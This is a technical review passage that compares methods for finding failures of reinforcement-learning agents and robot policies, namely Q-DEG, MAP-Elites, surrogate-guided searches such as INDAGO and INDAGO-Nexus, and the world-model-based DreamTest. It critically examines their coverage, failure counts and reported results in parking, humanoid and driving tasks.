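With 3,200 runs per search, Q-DEG found hundreds of scenes in which a model sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. These scenes were more varied than those from random changes or from an evolutionary search for failures alone, as measured with a separate image-recognition model. On the strongest model, π0.5, Q-DEG also found more such scenes than either alternative. Sampling uniformly from the whole range of settings found none for the weakest model, π0-FAST, because the sampled scenes were so unusual that π0-FAST failed every time.

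Zhao and colleagues then trained each model further on its own successful runs and tested it on scenes they had set aside.

| Model | Ordinary tasks, before | Ordinary tasks, after | Q-DEG scenes, before | Q-DEG scenes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 89.6% | 54.8% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 93.8% | 47.2% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 95.6% | 38.0% | 81.8% |

The improvement is large for two models, but π0-FAST gained hardly anything on the Q-DEG scenes and lost seven points on its ordinary tasks, though its success rate on the randomly changed scenes rose from 29% to 49%. Training on varied scenes was also not always best. On the scenes found by searching only for failures, π0.5 succeeded 58% of the time after training with Q-DEG scenes and 69% after training with scenes from that same search.

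### What a filled grid covers

A grid covers only the behaviours that its designer chose to measure. The 3-by-3 grid for the spacecraft has no descriptor for tilt. A crash from a level but very hard landing and a crash from coming down on its side could therefore fall into the same cell, and MAP-Elites would discard the one with the higher reward. All nine cells could be full without including any crash in which the craft landed on its side.

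Empty cells are ambiguous too. If the cell for fast landings on the pad is empty, such a landing may be impossible from any starting state, or the search may not have found one yet. Because the highest achievable share of filled cells is unknown, comparing methods on the same grid, as Mazouni and colleagues did, is safer than reporting that a test suite covers 60% of behaviours.

The meaning of a filled cell also depends on where the descriptor comes from. In MADRID, the ball's position is part of the starting configuration, so the search can fill all 160 cells by moving the ball around the pitch, without finding 160 kinds of failure. TiZero might make the same offside pass in 30 of them. Q-DEG's descriptor reflects how the model initially processes a scene, before it acts, so two scenes could fall in different cells because their tables are different colours, even if the robot misses the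 bowl in the same way. The two numbers that define Q-DEG's grid also account for only about half of the variation in the model's activity.

A wide range of behaviours doesn't guarantee a wide range of starts, either. According to *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018), the best candidates in a MAP-Elites grid are likely to come from a small part of the input space. Lin and colleagues observed this concentration when they ran the 2024 MAP-Elites method on their well-trained agents. The entropy values they report for 10,000 starts imply that the method's starts effectively occupied about 1% of the volume that random starts did in Cart Pole, and about 30% in Lunar Lander and Mountain Car. MAP-Elites found many failures in the Cart Pole search they plotted but missed a group in which the cart starts at the left end of its range,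 almost at rest, and running more tests did little to help.

The concentration also affected how soon the method found its first failure. The table gives the average number of tests over 20 searches.

| Environment | MAP-Elites | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 1,617 | 492 |
| Lunar Lander | 567 | 533 |
| Mountain Car | 656 | 2,177 |
| Humanoid | 1,789 | 1,261 |

MAP-Elites was clearly better only in Mountain Car, where reward guides the search towards failures. Lin and colleagues had to adapt the settings for every environment except Lunar Lander, so better descriptors might have improved the other results. But they used the original settings in Lunar Lander, where the method had shown a threefold advantage in 2024. It had no such advantage in finding the first failure of an agent that fails only 164 times in 100,000 random tests.

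A tester can check a coverage claim by measuring the failures with a descriptor that the search didn't use, such as the craft's tilt at first contact. If the failures all have nearly the same tilt, either the search missed failures at other tilts or the policy fails only near that one. A second search that uses tilt as a descriptor could help distinguish the two.

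## Predicting failures to save simulation: INDAGO and INDAGO-Nexus

MAP-Elites and Novelty Search run the policy on every candidate. This is practical in Lunar Lander, but if one run takes 30 seconds, a search with 50 candidates in each of 50 generations takes about 21 hours. If a surrogate predicts each candidate's outcome instead, the simulator only has to run the tests that the search finally selects. But a surrogate learns from examples of failure, and a well-trained policy rarely fails.

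### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

The fully trained humanoid agent in the 2018 experiments would have fallen only about three times in another 300,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained their surrogate on the agent's training history, in which weaker versions had fallen much more often.

The surrogate takes a starting configuration x and a description θ of the agent at that stage, such as how long it had trained and how randomly it was acting. Suppose the true failure probability is g(x) × h(θ), where g measures how hard the start is and h how weak the agent is. The early failures are then enough to learn g, and an error in h matters little because it doesn't change how the starts rank for a given agent. If the surrogate predicts 40% for one start and 10% for another, while the true figures are 0.4% and 0.1%, the tester still tries the start more likely to cause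 a failure first.

To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew many random starts, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this with new starts until the agent failed. The table gives medians over five agents per task.

| Task | Episodes, random starts | Episodes, surrogate | Time, random starts | Time, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
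| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

Training the surrogate took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. With that time included, the method was 27 times as fast as random testing for driving and 61 times as fast for the humanoid.

The surrogate is designed to select dangerous starts, so the share of these tests that fail is not the agent's failure rate. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to failures from starts that their method chose more often. To estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. The saving is much smaller than in the search for a single failure because a good estimate has to include every kind of failure, not just the easiest to find.

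This approach assumes that earlier versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. If an agent acquires a new weakness late in training, the training history will contain few examples of it.

### INDAGO's surrogate and searches

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, replaced the random draws with a guided search. Their tool, INDAGO, trains a small neural network to predict from the configuration alone whether the agent will fail. They train the network on data that excludes the agent's earliest training episodes, in which the agent acts almost at random and fails nearly everywhere.

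The experiments used three agents. One parks a car, and its configuration consists of 24 numbers that specify the target slot, the occupied slots, and the car's position and heading. Another keeps a humanoid walking from a start defined by 47 joint positions and velocities. The third uses camera images to drive along a track built from 12 road commands.

The surrogates were not very accurate:

| Agent | Precision | Recall |
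|---|---|---|
| Parking | 24% | 17% |
| Humanoid | 62% | 48% |
| Driving | 25% | 12% |

In Parking, about three quarters of the predicted failures were false alarms, and the surrogate missed 83% of the real ones. The true error rates may be higher, since Biagiola and Tonella appear to have chosen each surrogate from 36 combinations of settings by its results on the same held-out episodes. They argue that the surrogate only needs to guide the search roughly, because the simulator checks the final test anyway.

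Each INDAGO search returns one test, using either hill climbing or a genetic algorithm. Hill climbing starts from a configuration in which the agent failed during training, makes several altered copies, moves to the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeats until time runs out. The genetic algorithm evolves a population of such configurations and regularly replaces the worst with other recorded failures.

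Both methods can use the surrogate to decide what to mutate by calculating how much a slight increase in each number in the configuration would change the prediction. If the rate of change is 0.02 for the car's position and 0.30 for its heading, the search increases the heading. For example, an agent that can park when it starts facing the slot may fail when it starts facing away from it.

INDAGO rejects invalid changes, such as placing a parked car in the target slot or making a track cross itself. Biagiola and Tonella also continued training the agents on the failed tests. The agents learned to pass them, which is good evidence that the tests were solvable.

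The table shows the average number of failures in 100 tests. "Best of random" is the method of Uesato and colleagues. Both INDAGO searches start from recorded failures and use the guided mutation.

| Agent | Random | Best of random | Hill climbing | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1 | 13 | 13 | 27 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Driving | 1 | 5 | 11 | 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella report that hill climbing found 50% more failures than the best-of-random method. The rounded averages in the table are 27 and 19 failures, a 42% increase, and none of the gain comes from Parking. Valid parking layouts are easy to generate, so a random sample can include many promising ones. Most random tracks are invalid, so altering a valid track is more efficient than drawing new ones.

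If the training history contains too few failures, the surrogate can instead predict how close an episode came to failing. Biagiola and Tonella tried this on agents trained in easier conditions, whose histories contained only 17 usable failures for Parking and 13 for Driving. For Driving, the surrogate predicted how far the car would stray from the centre of the track, which led to 10 failures per 100 tests, compared with 3 for a pass-or-fail surrogate. For the humanoid, it predicted how close the body would come to falling, and failures rose from 3 to 12. There was no gain in Parking, where the surrogate predicted the length of the episode, which may only reflect how far away the slot was.

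### Clusters and entropy

The genetic algorithm found 42 driving failures and hill climbing found 11, but the 42 could all be the same failure. To check this, Biagiola and Tonella recorded each failing run as a trajectory, meaning the car's position or the humanoid's height at every step. They padded the shorter trajectories with zeros so that all had the same length, then grouped similar ones with k-means. This algorithm places k centres, assigns each trajectory to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

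INDAGO chooses the number of clusters, k, using the silhouette score, which is high when trajectories are close to others in their own cluster and far from those in the nearest other cluster. It accepts a larger k only if the score improves by at least 20%. The failures of all the methods under comparison must be clustered together, because if they were clustered separately, all of a method's clusters would contain its failures. A method's number of different failures is then counted as the number of clusters that contain at least one of its failures.

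Entropy measures how evenly the failures are spread over the clusters. If a share ηᵢ of a method's failures is in cluster i, the entropy is

H = −Σ ηᵢ log₂ ηᵢ,

and dividing by log₂ k gives a value between 0 and 100%. Suppose eight failures fall into four clusters as 4, 2, 2 and 0. The shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so H = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. Dividing by log₂ 4 = 2 gives 75%. Eight failures in one cluster would give 0%, and two in each would give 100%. The formula in the INDAGO paper lacks the minus sign, which must be a misprint, since its published entropies are positive.

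A method can reach every cluster and still have low entropy. With 97 failures in one cluster and one in each of the other three, the entropy is 12%. INDAGO's genetic algorithm had a similar result in Driving. The entropy was 97.6% when Biagiola and Tonella clustered the tracks, but 12.7% when they clustered the trajectories. The algorithm had found many different roads on which the car failed in much the same way. Hill climbing scored 83.8% for tracks and 86.7% for trajectories, so Biagiola and Tonella recommend it unless the tester wants only a large number of failures.

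### Two objectives in INDAGO-Nexus

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, made variety an explicit aim of the search. Their tool, INDAGO-Nexus, keeps INDAGO's surrogate but gives each candidate two scores, the predicted failure probability and the distance from the tests already chosen. Suppose a search produces these four candidates:

| Test | Predicted failure probability | Distance from chosen tests |
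|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 2 |
| B | 0.85 | 7 |
| C | 0.60 | 9 |
| D | 0.70 | 5 |

B is better than D on both scores, so there is no reason to prefer D. No candidate beats A, B or C on both scores, so these three form the Pareto front. A is the most likely to fail, C is the most unusual, and B is a compromise.

Only one test from the front enters the archive of chosen tests. It can be the test with the highest predicted failure probability, which is A, or the knee point, where a further gain on one score would mean a large loss on the other. Moving from A to B lowers the probability by 0.10 and adds 5 units of distance. Moving from B to C lowers the probability by another 0.25 and adds only 2 units, so the knee is B.

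Bartlett and colleagues tried two ways to measure distance. The simpler is the average Euclidean (straight-line) distance to all archived tests, but under this measure an exact copy of an archived test can score as high as a new test. If the archive holds two tests, a candidate at distance 7 from each scores 7, and so does a copy of one if the other is 14 away. The alternative compresses the configurations to fewer numbers, groups them, and measures the distance to the nearest group's centre.

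The scale of each number also matters. Without rescaling, moving the target from slot 1 to slot 20 changes the configuration by 19 units, while reversing the car's heading changes it by 0.5. Bartlett and colleagues set an upper bound of about 20 for the distance, but if all 24 numbers in Parking lay between 0 and 1, the distance could not exceed √24, or about 4.9. Bartlett and colleagues may therefore not have rescaled the numbers, in which case the search would strongly favor changing the target slot over changing the heading.

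### Repairs and restarts

Like INDAGO's genetic algorithm, INDAGO-Nexus starts from recorded failures and uses crossover and surrogate-guided mutation, but it repairs invalid configurations after a mutation instead of rejecting them. For example, if a mutation moves the target to slot 8, where a car is already parked, a repair could remove that car and keep the new target.

To detect when a search has stalled, the program tracks the hypervolume, which for two scores is the area that the Pareto front encloses. In the example, measured from zero, A adds a strip 2 wide and 0.95 high, B adds one 5 wide and 0.85 high, and C adds one 2 wide and 0.60 high. D adds nothing, so the total is 7.35. A new test with probability 0.80 and distance 8 would raise it to 7.55.

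If the hypervolume changes by less than 0.000005 over ten generations, or the search reaches 50 generations, the program archives one test and starts again with a new population. Because the archive has grown, the distance score now favours different candidates. The simulator runs the archived tests only after all the searches have finished. The printed pseudocode leaves out the steps that advance its counters and score the offspring, so reimplementations should follow the description in the text.

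### Results over 50 runs

Bartlett and colleagues compared INDAGO-Nexus with INDAGO's genetic algorithm on the three original agents. Like Biagiola and Tonella, they counted each occupied cluster as one unique failure, but they compressed the trajectories before clustering. The table gives medians over 50 runs, with INDAGO-Nexus first. "Input" refers to the configurations and "output" to the trajectories.

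| Agent | Unique failures | Input entropy | Output entropy | Time to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 7 / 5 | 64% / 0% | 62% / 49% | 123 / 151 |
| Humanoid | 1 / 1 | 0% / 29% | 0% / 0% | 96 / 151 |
| Driving | 5.5 / 3 | 57% / 62% | 72% / 34% | 1,072 / 3,252 |

In Parking, INDAGO-Nexus found more kinds of failure but fewer failures in total, 10 compared with 14.5. This trade-off is reasonable for a developer who wants to know what to repair. With the humanoid, INDAGO-Nexus found no more unique failures, and the total fell from 2 to 1.

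The times have no stated unit, but they correspond to reductions of 18%, 36% and 67%. The time to a first failure should depend heavily on luck, but INDAGO's times hardly varied. In Parking, the middle half of its 50 runs differed by only 0.03. INDAGO's times probably reflect a fixed time limit for each search, whereas INDAGO-Nexus stops when progress stalls. Some of the driving experiments also ran on a considerably faster computer, so the 67% reduction is particularly uncertain.

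### What "up to 83%" rests on

The paper's headline result is that INDAGO-Nexus finds "up to 83%" more unique failures. That figure comes from Driving, where it found 5.5 against 3. The gain was 40% in Parking and zero for the humanoid.

The difference from INDAGO is statistically significant, but its size is much less certain than "83%" suggests. With 50 runs, a median of 5.5 is the midpoint between the two middle results, probably 5 and 6. A median of 5 would have made the gain 67%, and a median of 6 would have made it 100%. Another version of INDAGO-Nexus, which differed only in the evolutionary algorithm, had a median of 5. The results also varied widely between runs, with the middle half spanning six clusters.

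The choice of baseline may matter more. Bartlett and colleagues chose the genetic algorithm because it had found the most failures in the original study. But Biagiola and Tonella had already found that its failures were less varied than those from hill climbing, particularly in Driving. A comparison with hill climbing would show whether INDAGO-Nexus improves on the INDAGO search that found more varied failures.

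It is also unclear which part of INDAGO-Nexus produced the gains, because it differs from INDAGO in its selection, repairs and restarts as well as its second objective. Comparing its two ways of choosing a test from the Pareto front partly answers this. In Parking, the choice evidently mattered, since the knee point led to 7 unique failures and the highest predicted failure probability led to 4. In Driving, the highest prediction did slightly better than the knee point, with 6 unique failures, so the knee point can't explain the advantage over INDAGO there.

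Choosing the highest prediction in Parking also led to fewer failures in total, 7 instead of 10. A search that maximizes a weak surrogate's prediction may end at configurations where the prediction is wrong. Uesato and colleagues warned of this in 2018, so they picked the configuration with the highest prediction from a random sample instead of searching all configurations for the highest one.

### Different trajectories, same mistake

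INDAGO-Nexus rewards varied configurations in the hope that they will lead to varied failures. The Driving results give little support for this. INDAGO-Nexus's failing tracks were no more varied than INDAGO's, and if anything slightly less, but the car's trajectories were much more varied. Some other part of the method may have caused the improvement. INDAGO's 42 driving failures had already shown the reverse, with varied tracks leading to similar trajectories. This could happen, for example, if the car left most of the roads at the first bend.

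In Parking, clustering may also exaggerate the variety of the failures. The trajectories record the car's position in the car park, not its position relative to the target. If the agent makes the same mistake at slots 3 and 18, such as turning too late and clipping the neighbouring car, its two paths will be very different and will probably fall into different clusters. A search that spreads out the target slots can therefore raise the number of unique failures without finding a second mistake. Recording positions relative to the target would reduce this effect.

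Padding with zeros can also make similar runs look different. In Parking, the position (0, 0) is the centre of the car park. If one run crashes at step 30 and another makes the same mistake at step 50, the first run's padded record has the car sitting in the centre for the last 20 steps.

A cluster can also contain failures with different causes. Two humanoids may fall at the same speed, one because of a weak ankle movement and the other because it leans too far back. A developer couldn't tell them apart from a record of height alone. To find out whether two failures share a cause, a developer could repair the policy using one of them and check whether the other disappears.

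### Other surrogates

A later version of INDAGO-Nexus, posted in May 2026, compares five types of surrogate on the same three agents. According to Xu and colleagues, the comparison showed that the best type depends on the environment. Their own tests of five surrogates showed the same. INDAGO's type of neural network ranked the recorded failures best in Parking, while a polynomial model ranked them best for the humanoid and for driving. A tester with a new agent should therefore compare several types on held-out training episodes, which requires no extra simulation.

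All five predict failure from the configuration alone, although the training history also records what the agent saw and did at each step. In *Surrogate Reloaded*, van den Wildenberg (2025) proposed replacing INDAGO's network with an LSTM, a network that processes sequences. Recorded episodes supply these sequences for training, but a new configuration has none until the simulator runs it or another model predicts the episode.

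## Recounting failures after removing repeats and outdated labels: DreamTest

DreamTest (Xu et al., October 2026) uses a learned model to predict the whole episode that would follow from a new configuration. Before comparing it with earlier surrogates, Xu and colleagues changed the method of comparison. Earlier studies measured a surrogate's accuracy against the outcomes in the training log, which come from an agent that was still training. Those studies also counted every failing test as a discovery, although a search that starts from recorded failures can return one of them unchanged.

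### Rerunning the recorded configurations

Xu and colleagues reran most of the logged configurations once each with the finished agent. They used INDAGO's three tasks and called the driving task DonkeyCar, after its simulator.

| Task | Configurations rerun | Failures that now passed | Passes that now failed | Labels changed | Failure rate, old and new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.0% | 2.6%, 1.4% |
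| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.9% | 7.0%, 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 10.0% | 11.5%, 12.8% |

Only 2% of the Parking labels changed, but nearly all the labels in that log are passes. Of the recorded failures that were rerun, 71 now passed. That is at least 54% of them, because the whole log contains 132 failures and not all were rerun. A search that starts from recorded failures would therefore begin mostly from configurations the finished agent can handle. The same calculation gives lower bounds of 52% for Humanoid and 34% for DonkeyCar.

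A changed label doesn't prove that the agent changed. The Humanoid and DonkeyCar simulators are not deterministic, and agents also take some random actions during training. If an agent fails from a certain start half the time, two runs from that start will disagree half the time. With an unchanged agent, about as many failures would turn into passes as passes into failures. The Humanoid counts, 439 and 406, are close enough to be consistent with an unchanged agent. The Parking counts are far too lopsided for that, so that agent had clearly improved. Surprisingly, the finished DonkeyCar agent failed on more of the logged roads than the agents in training had.

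Old failures can be of little use in testing. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues also tested their humanoid by rerunning its recorded training failures, starting with the most recent, and it took a median of 10,000 episodes before an agent failed. Biagiola and Tonella warned that an agent may have adapted to its earlier failures, and they did not start their searches from the first 30% of the training log. They still used the recorded outcomes to measure their surrogates' accuracy.

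### How a search returns what it was given

INDAGO's searches start from recorded failures. Hill climbing keeps the starting configuration if no altered copy scores higher, and the genetic algorithm copies its best candidates unchanged into the next generation. Either search can therefore return a recorded failure as the proposed test.

Such a test may well fail, but the search has contributed little. When Biagiola and Tonella reran recorded failures in Parking, they got 31 failures in 100 tests, more than the 27 from INDAGO's genetic algorithm and the 13 from hill climbing. In Driving, reruns produced 13 failures, compared with 42 from the genetic algorithm and 11 from hill climbing. They recommended using both reruns and new tests, but their failure counts for the searches did not separate repeated failures from new ones.

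Xu and colleagues count only novel failures. A test must fail in the simulator, and its configuration must not match one already logged as failing.

### Predicting an episode step by step

A world model is a learned model of how a situation changes after each action. DreamTest trains one on the step-by-step observations, actions and rewards in the agent's training log. Earlier surrogates used only each episode's configuration and outcome.

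Given a new configuration, the model produces an internal description of the starting situation. It then repeatedly predicts the agent's next action and the situation that follows. It receives the configuration again at every step, so that the shape of a bend, for example, is still available when the imagined car reaches it. At each step, it also predicts the probability d that the episode ends there and the probability y that an episode ending there is a failure.

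The score for one imagined episode is

s = Σₜ Sₜ₋₁ · dₜ · yₜ,

where Sₜ₋₁ is the probability that the episode is still running after step t − 1. For an imagined parking attempt of three steps, the calculation might look like this:

| Step | d | Probability of ending here | y | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, plus the remaining 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.180 |

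The score is 0.605, mostly from step 2, where the car probably hits something. The last step gets the remaining 0.09 so that the probabilities of ending add up to 1. DreamTest generates several such episodes for each configuration and averages their scores. The episodes differ because the model makes random draws.

The weighting is useful because the failure predictor learns only from the final steps of recorded episodes, so its prediction halfway through a drive means little unless the drive is likely to end there. In this example, taking the highest prediction would give 0.9, and taking the last would give 0.4.

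When scoring, DreamTest imitates the actions in the log rather than running the finished policy, and those actions may mix the behavior of weaker and stronger versions of the agent. The model also learns from the log's original pass and fail labels. Rerunning the configurations therefore corrected the evaluation, but not the data that DreamTest learned from. Uesato and colleagues had reduced this problem by giving their surrogate the agent's training time as an input.

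### How well the scores rank failures

Xu and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve. Suppose a tester sorts all configurations by score and works down the list. The area is roughly the average share of real failures among the configurations tried so far, taken over the whole range from finding the first failure to finding them all. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking gives the failure rate. With the new labels, the results were:

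| Task | Random ranking | DreamTest | Best other surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.014 | 0.120 | 0.061 |
| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.198 | 0.177 |
| DonkeyCar | 0.128 | 0.422 | 0.304 |

DreamTest's lead was significant over all five other surrogates in Parking and DonkeyCar, but not over the best two for the humanoid. The outdated labels would have made its advantage look larger in every task, for example 111% instead of 97% in Parking. DreamTest also had the highest average on five sets of unusual configurations, such as parking slots missing from the training data and roads with sharper curves, and its lead there was significant in 23 of 25 comparisons.

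Even the best ranking contains many false alarms. In Parking, 0.120 is more than eight times the random level, but most high-scoring configurations will still pass.

The imagined episodes account for much of the accuracy in DonkeyCar. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained network but predicted failure directly from the configuration, accuracy in DonkeyCar fell from 0.393 to 0.177 (measured with the old labels). It fell from 0.156 to 0.121 in Parking and hardly at all for the humanoid. The humanoid's configuration is its initial pose and movement, which may largely determine whether it keeps its balance, whereas the outcome of a drive depends on many later decisions.

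However, the imagined episodes are inaccurate in detail. After 30 steps, their typical error in DonkeyCar was 0.55 standard deviations, only slightly below the 0.60 from predicting the average training episode. For the humanoid, the corresponding errors were 0.48 and 0.53. The imagined episodes are therefore accurate enough to help rank configurations, but not to explain a particular crash.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven world models that generate the camera images a robot policy would see. It compares policies' failures in these models with their failures in ordinary simulators and on a real robot. In a set of simulated two-armed tasks, the models' rates of planning and execution errors were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. The model that tracked success rates best still did poorly at reproducing the stages at which different policies failed.

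Zhang and colleagues also looked at small scene changes that sharply lowered a policy's success rate. In the two-armed tasks, 95% of the models' responses understated the change. DreamTest is a different kind of model and runs every selected test in the real simulator, so these errors can't create false failures in its results. But a surrogate with the same weakness could miss the point where a slightly altered road becomes dangerous. Xu and colleagues hope to turn imagined episodes into readable failure reports, and a developer would need to check each one against a real run.

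### Novel failures in 50 simulator runs

Xu and colleagues combined each surrogate with up to three search methods and used each combination to produce 50 tests. Two of the methods were INDAGO's genetic algorithm and hill climbing. The third, ranking, draws 3,000 new configurations at random and selects the 50 with the highest scores. For each type of surrogate, the table gives the best average over ten repetitions, using the combined predictions of ten trained models.

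| Task | DreamTest | Best other surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 (hill climbing) | 11.2 (genetic algorithm) | significant, p = 0.019 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 (ranking) | 17.6 (hill climbing) | not significant, p = 0.10 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 (ranking) | 6.8 (ranking) | significant, p = 0.005 |

Choosing the best search after seeing the results can make a method look better than it is. Here this probably favours the other surrogates, because their figure is the best of 11 combinations and DreamTest's is the best of three. The surrogates' order can reverse when they use the same search. In Parking, the genetic algorithm found 11.2 novel failures with INDAGO's network and 10.1 with DreamTest.

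Combining ten models also greatly increased the number of novel failures found. A single DreamTest model found at most 10.2 in Parking and 12.7 for the humanoid, while ten of INDAGO's much simpler networks together found more in both cases. Among single models, DreamTest's lead for the humanoid is smaller than the paper's text suggests, because the text gives 10.8 as the best result for another surrogate but the results table lists 11.7 for a polynomial model.

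MDPFuzz and random testing did far worse. In Parking, MDPFuzz averaged 0.5 novel failures with its familiarity measure and 0.7 without it, and random testing averaged 0.5. All three averaged less than one in DonkeyCar and at most four for the humanoid. INDAGO-Nexus, whose released code supports only Parking, averaged 5.7 there.

Fifty runs are very few for a fuzzer. When Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues replicated the MDPFuzz experiments, they allowed 5,000 tests and used the first 1,000 to prepare its seeds. A fuzzer improves by mutating promising starts over many rounds, so in 50 runs it can hardly do better than chance. DreamTest begins with thousands of recorded training episodes. The comparison is useful to a tester who has such a log and can do only 50 more runs, but it doesn't show how MDPFuzz would do in a longer search.

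The random result for DonkeyCar is also hard to explain. The finished agent failed on 12.8% of the logged roads, so 50 similar roads should produce about six failures, yet random testing found fewer than one. In the other two tasks, the random results roughly match the failure rates. The random roads in DonkeyCar may have been easier than those in the log, or the reruns may have used different conditions. The size of DreamTest's advantage over random testing in DonkeyCar is therefore uncertain.

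### Why the genetic algorithm repeated old crashes

The old way of counting, which included repeats, would have reversed one of the DonkeyCar results. With DreamTest's scores, the genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 were exact repeats of recorded failures and only 3.8 were novel. Ranking found 12.2 novel failures, more than three times as many. With repeats included, the genetic algorithm would have appeared to find about three times as many failures as ranking.

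Xu and colleagues suggest that the accuracy of DreamTest's surrogate may have trapped the search near known failures. Suppose a recorded road on which the car crashes has a score of 0.95, and small changes to it produce roads with scores of 0.90 and 0.70. The genetic algorithm keeps the original. Another dangerous road may exist, but the search might only be able to reach it through safe roads with scores near 0.2, which it would discard. A less accurate surrogate might wrongly give one of the altered roads a score of 0.97. The search would then move away from the original and might find a different crash.

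Ranking avoids this problem. It scores 3,000 new roads and takes the best 50, rather than starting from recorded failures or improving one road at a time, so an accurate surrogate can only help.

The other DonkeyCar results give this explanation mixed support. The two least accurate surrogates found the most novel failures with the genetic algorithm (5.5 and 6.7), but three others that were also less accurate than DreamTest found only 0.9 to 1.6. Combining ten copies of INDAGO's network raised its total from 0.4 to 5.5, although averaging should make predictions less noisy. How each surrogate scores the recorded failures it was trained on may matter as much as its overall accuracy.

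A score for variety doesn't necessarily prevent repeats either. In INDAGO-Nexus, Bartlett and colleagues reward distance from the tests already chosen, but not from the recorded failures that the search starts with. Rewarding distance from both would make the search less likely to return its starting points.

### A difference in the fourth decimal place

Removing exact repeats leaves near-copies. Xu and colleagues treat two configurations as the same only if all their numbers agree after rounding to four decimal places. Suppose the log records a parking failure in which the car starts at position 1.8300 with heading 0.9600. Changing one number is enough to make a novel failure:

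| Changed setting | New value | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Position, if measured in metres | 1.8301 | a tenth of a millimetre |
| Heading, in full turns | 0.9601 | 0.036 degrees |

The car would almost certainly make the same mistake in all three cases. Rounding can separate even closer values. Positions 1.83004 and 1.83006 differ by 0.00002 but round to 1.8300 and 1.8301.

The rule also compares tests only with the training log, so, as stated, it would count a new configuration twice if a search proposed it twice. It ignores recorded passes, so if the finished agent fails on a road it completed during training, rerunning that road counts as a discovery. This is reasonable, since nobody knew the finished agent would fail there, but such failures can be found without a search, by rerunning roads from the log.

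A stricter rule could require each new failure to differ from every recorded one by a minimum amount, for example 5% of the permitted range in one setting. Any single cutoff would be arbitrary, so a tester could report the count for several. Repeats are still worth listing separately, because the 33 repeated DonkeyCar crashes are real failures of the finished agent, and a tester could not tell from the log alone which recorded failures still occur.

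### Counting clusters at every size

To check for near-copies, Xu and colleagues grouped the novel failures by how the agent behaved, much as INDAGO does, but they repeated the analysis for every number of clusters, k, from 2 to 40 instead of choosing one. For each k, they counted how many clusters each method reached.

With ranking, DreamTest reached the most clusters for almost every k in Parking and for the humanoid. In DonkeyCar, several other surrogates reached more when k was small, but DreamTest led when k was larger. With the genetic algorithm, DreamTest was clearly ahead in Parking and for the humanoid but not in DonkeyCar, where it averaged 1.1 clusters, compared with 4.8 with ranking. With hill climbing, it had a large lead only in Parking.

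Testing every k prevents a method from winning because of one lucky choice of k, but it doesn't separate the variety of the failures from their number. Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds of failure and two methods find them at random. A method with 12 failures will reach about 9 kinds on average, and one with 7 will reach about 6. The first method reaches more kinds only because it found more failures, even though both sets are equally varied. When k is large, the number of clusters a method covers is close to its number of failures.

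A tester with a fixed budget may not care why one method finds more kinds of failure. But to show that DreamTest's failures are more varied, Xu and colleagues would have to compare equal numbers of failures from each method.

The clusters also depend on what the researchers recorded. For DonkeyCar, they recorded the car's distance from the centre of the road instead of its position on the map, so the same mistake on two bends can fall into one cluster. For Parking, they kept INDAGO's record of the car's position, which can still split one mistake into several clusters.

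### Computing time and remaining limits

Training one world model takes about 20 minutes for Parking or the humanoid and an hour for DonkeyCar, compared with less than ten minutes for INDAGO's network. Ranking 3,000 configurations with ten models takes about 30 seconds. A complete search, including the 50 simulator runs, takes 2 to 30 minutes with ranking and 25 minutes to two hours with the genetic algorithm. Hill climbing takes 30 to 60 minutes in Parking and for the humanoid, but 30 to 40 hours in DonkeyCar, because most small changes to the recorded roads make them invalid.

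DreamTest saves time only if each simulator run is slow enough. Training ten Parking models one after another takes 200 minutes, and a hill-climbing search adds about 45. At a failure rate of 1.4%, random testing needs about 1,040 runs to find 14.5 failures, so random testing would be faster if a run took less than about 14 seconds. Once the models exist, another search takes only about 45 minutes, and the break-even point falls to about three seconds per run. DreamTest therefore makes most sense for slow simulators and physical robots.

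Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they acknowledge that this makes their labels and failure counts noisy. Biagiola and Tonella had run each humanoid and driving test ten times and counted a failure only if the agent failed more than half the runs. Without repeats, 12 novel failures could come from 12 roads on which the car always crashes, or from 48 on which it crashes a quarter of the time. A developer would find the second kind much harder to reproduce.

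Xu and colleagues also caution that novel configurations and behaviour clusters are only stand-ins for separate defects, and that results on three agents may not apply to others. DreamTest needs a log of every training step, which a tester may not have for an agent trained by someone else. They expect DreamTest's larger and more varied sets of failures to help developers retrain agents, but they did not test this.
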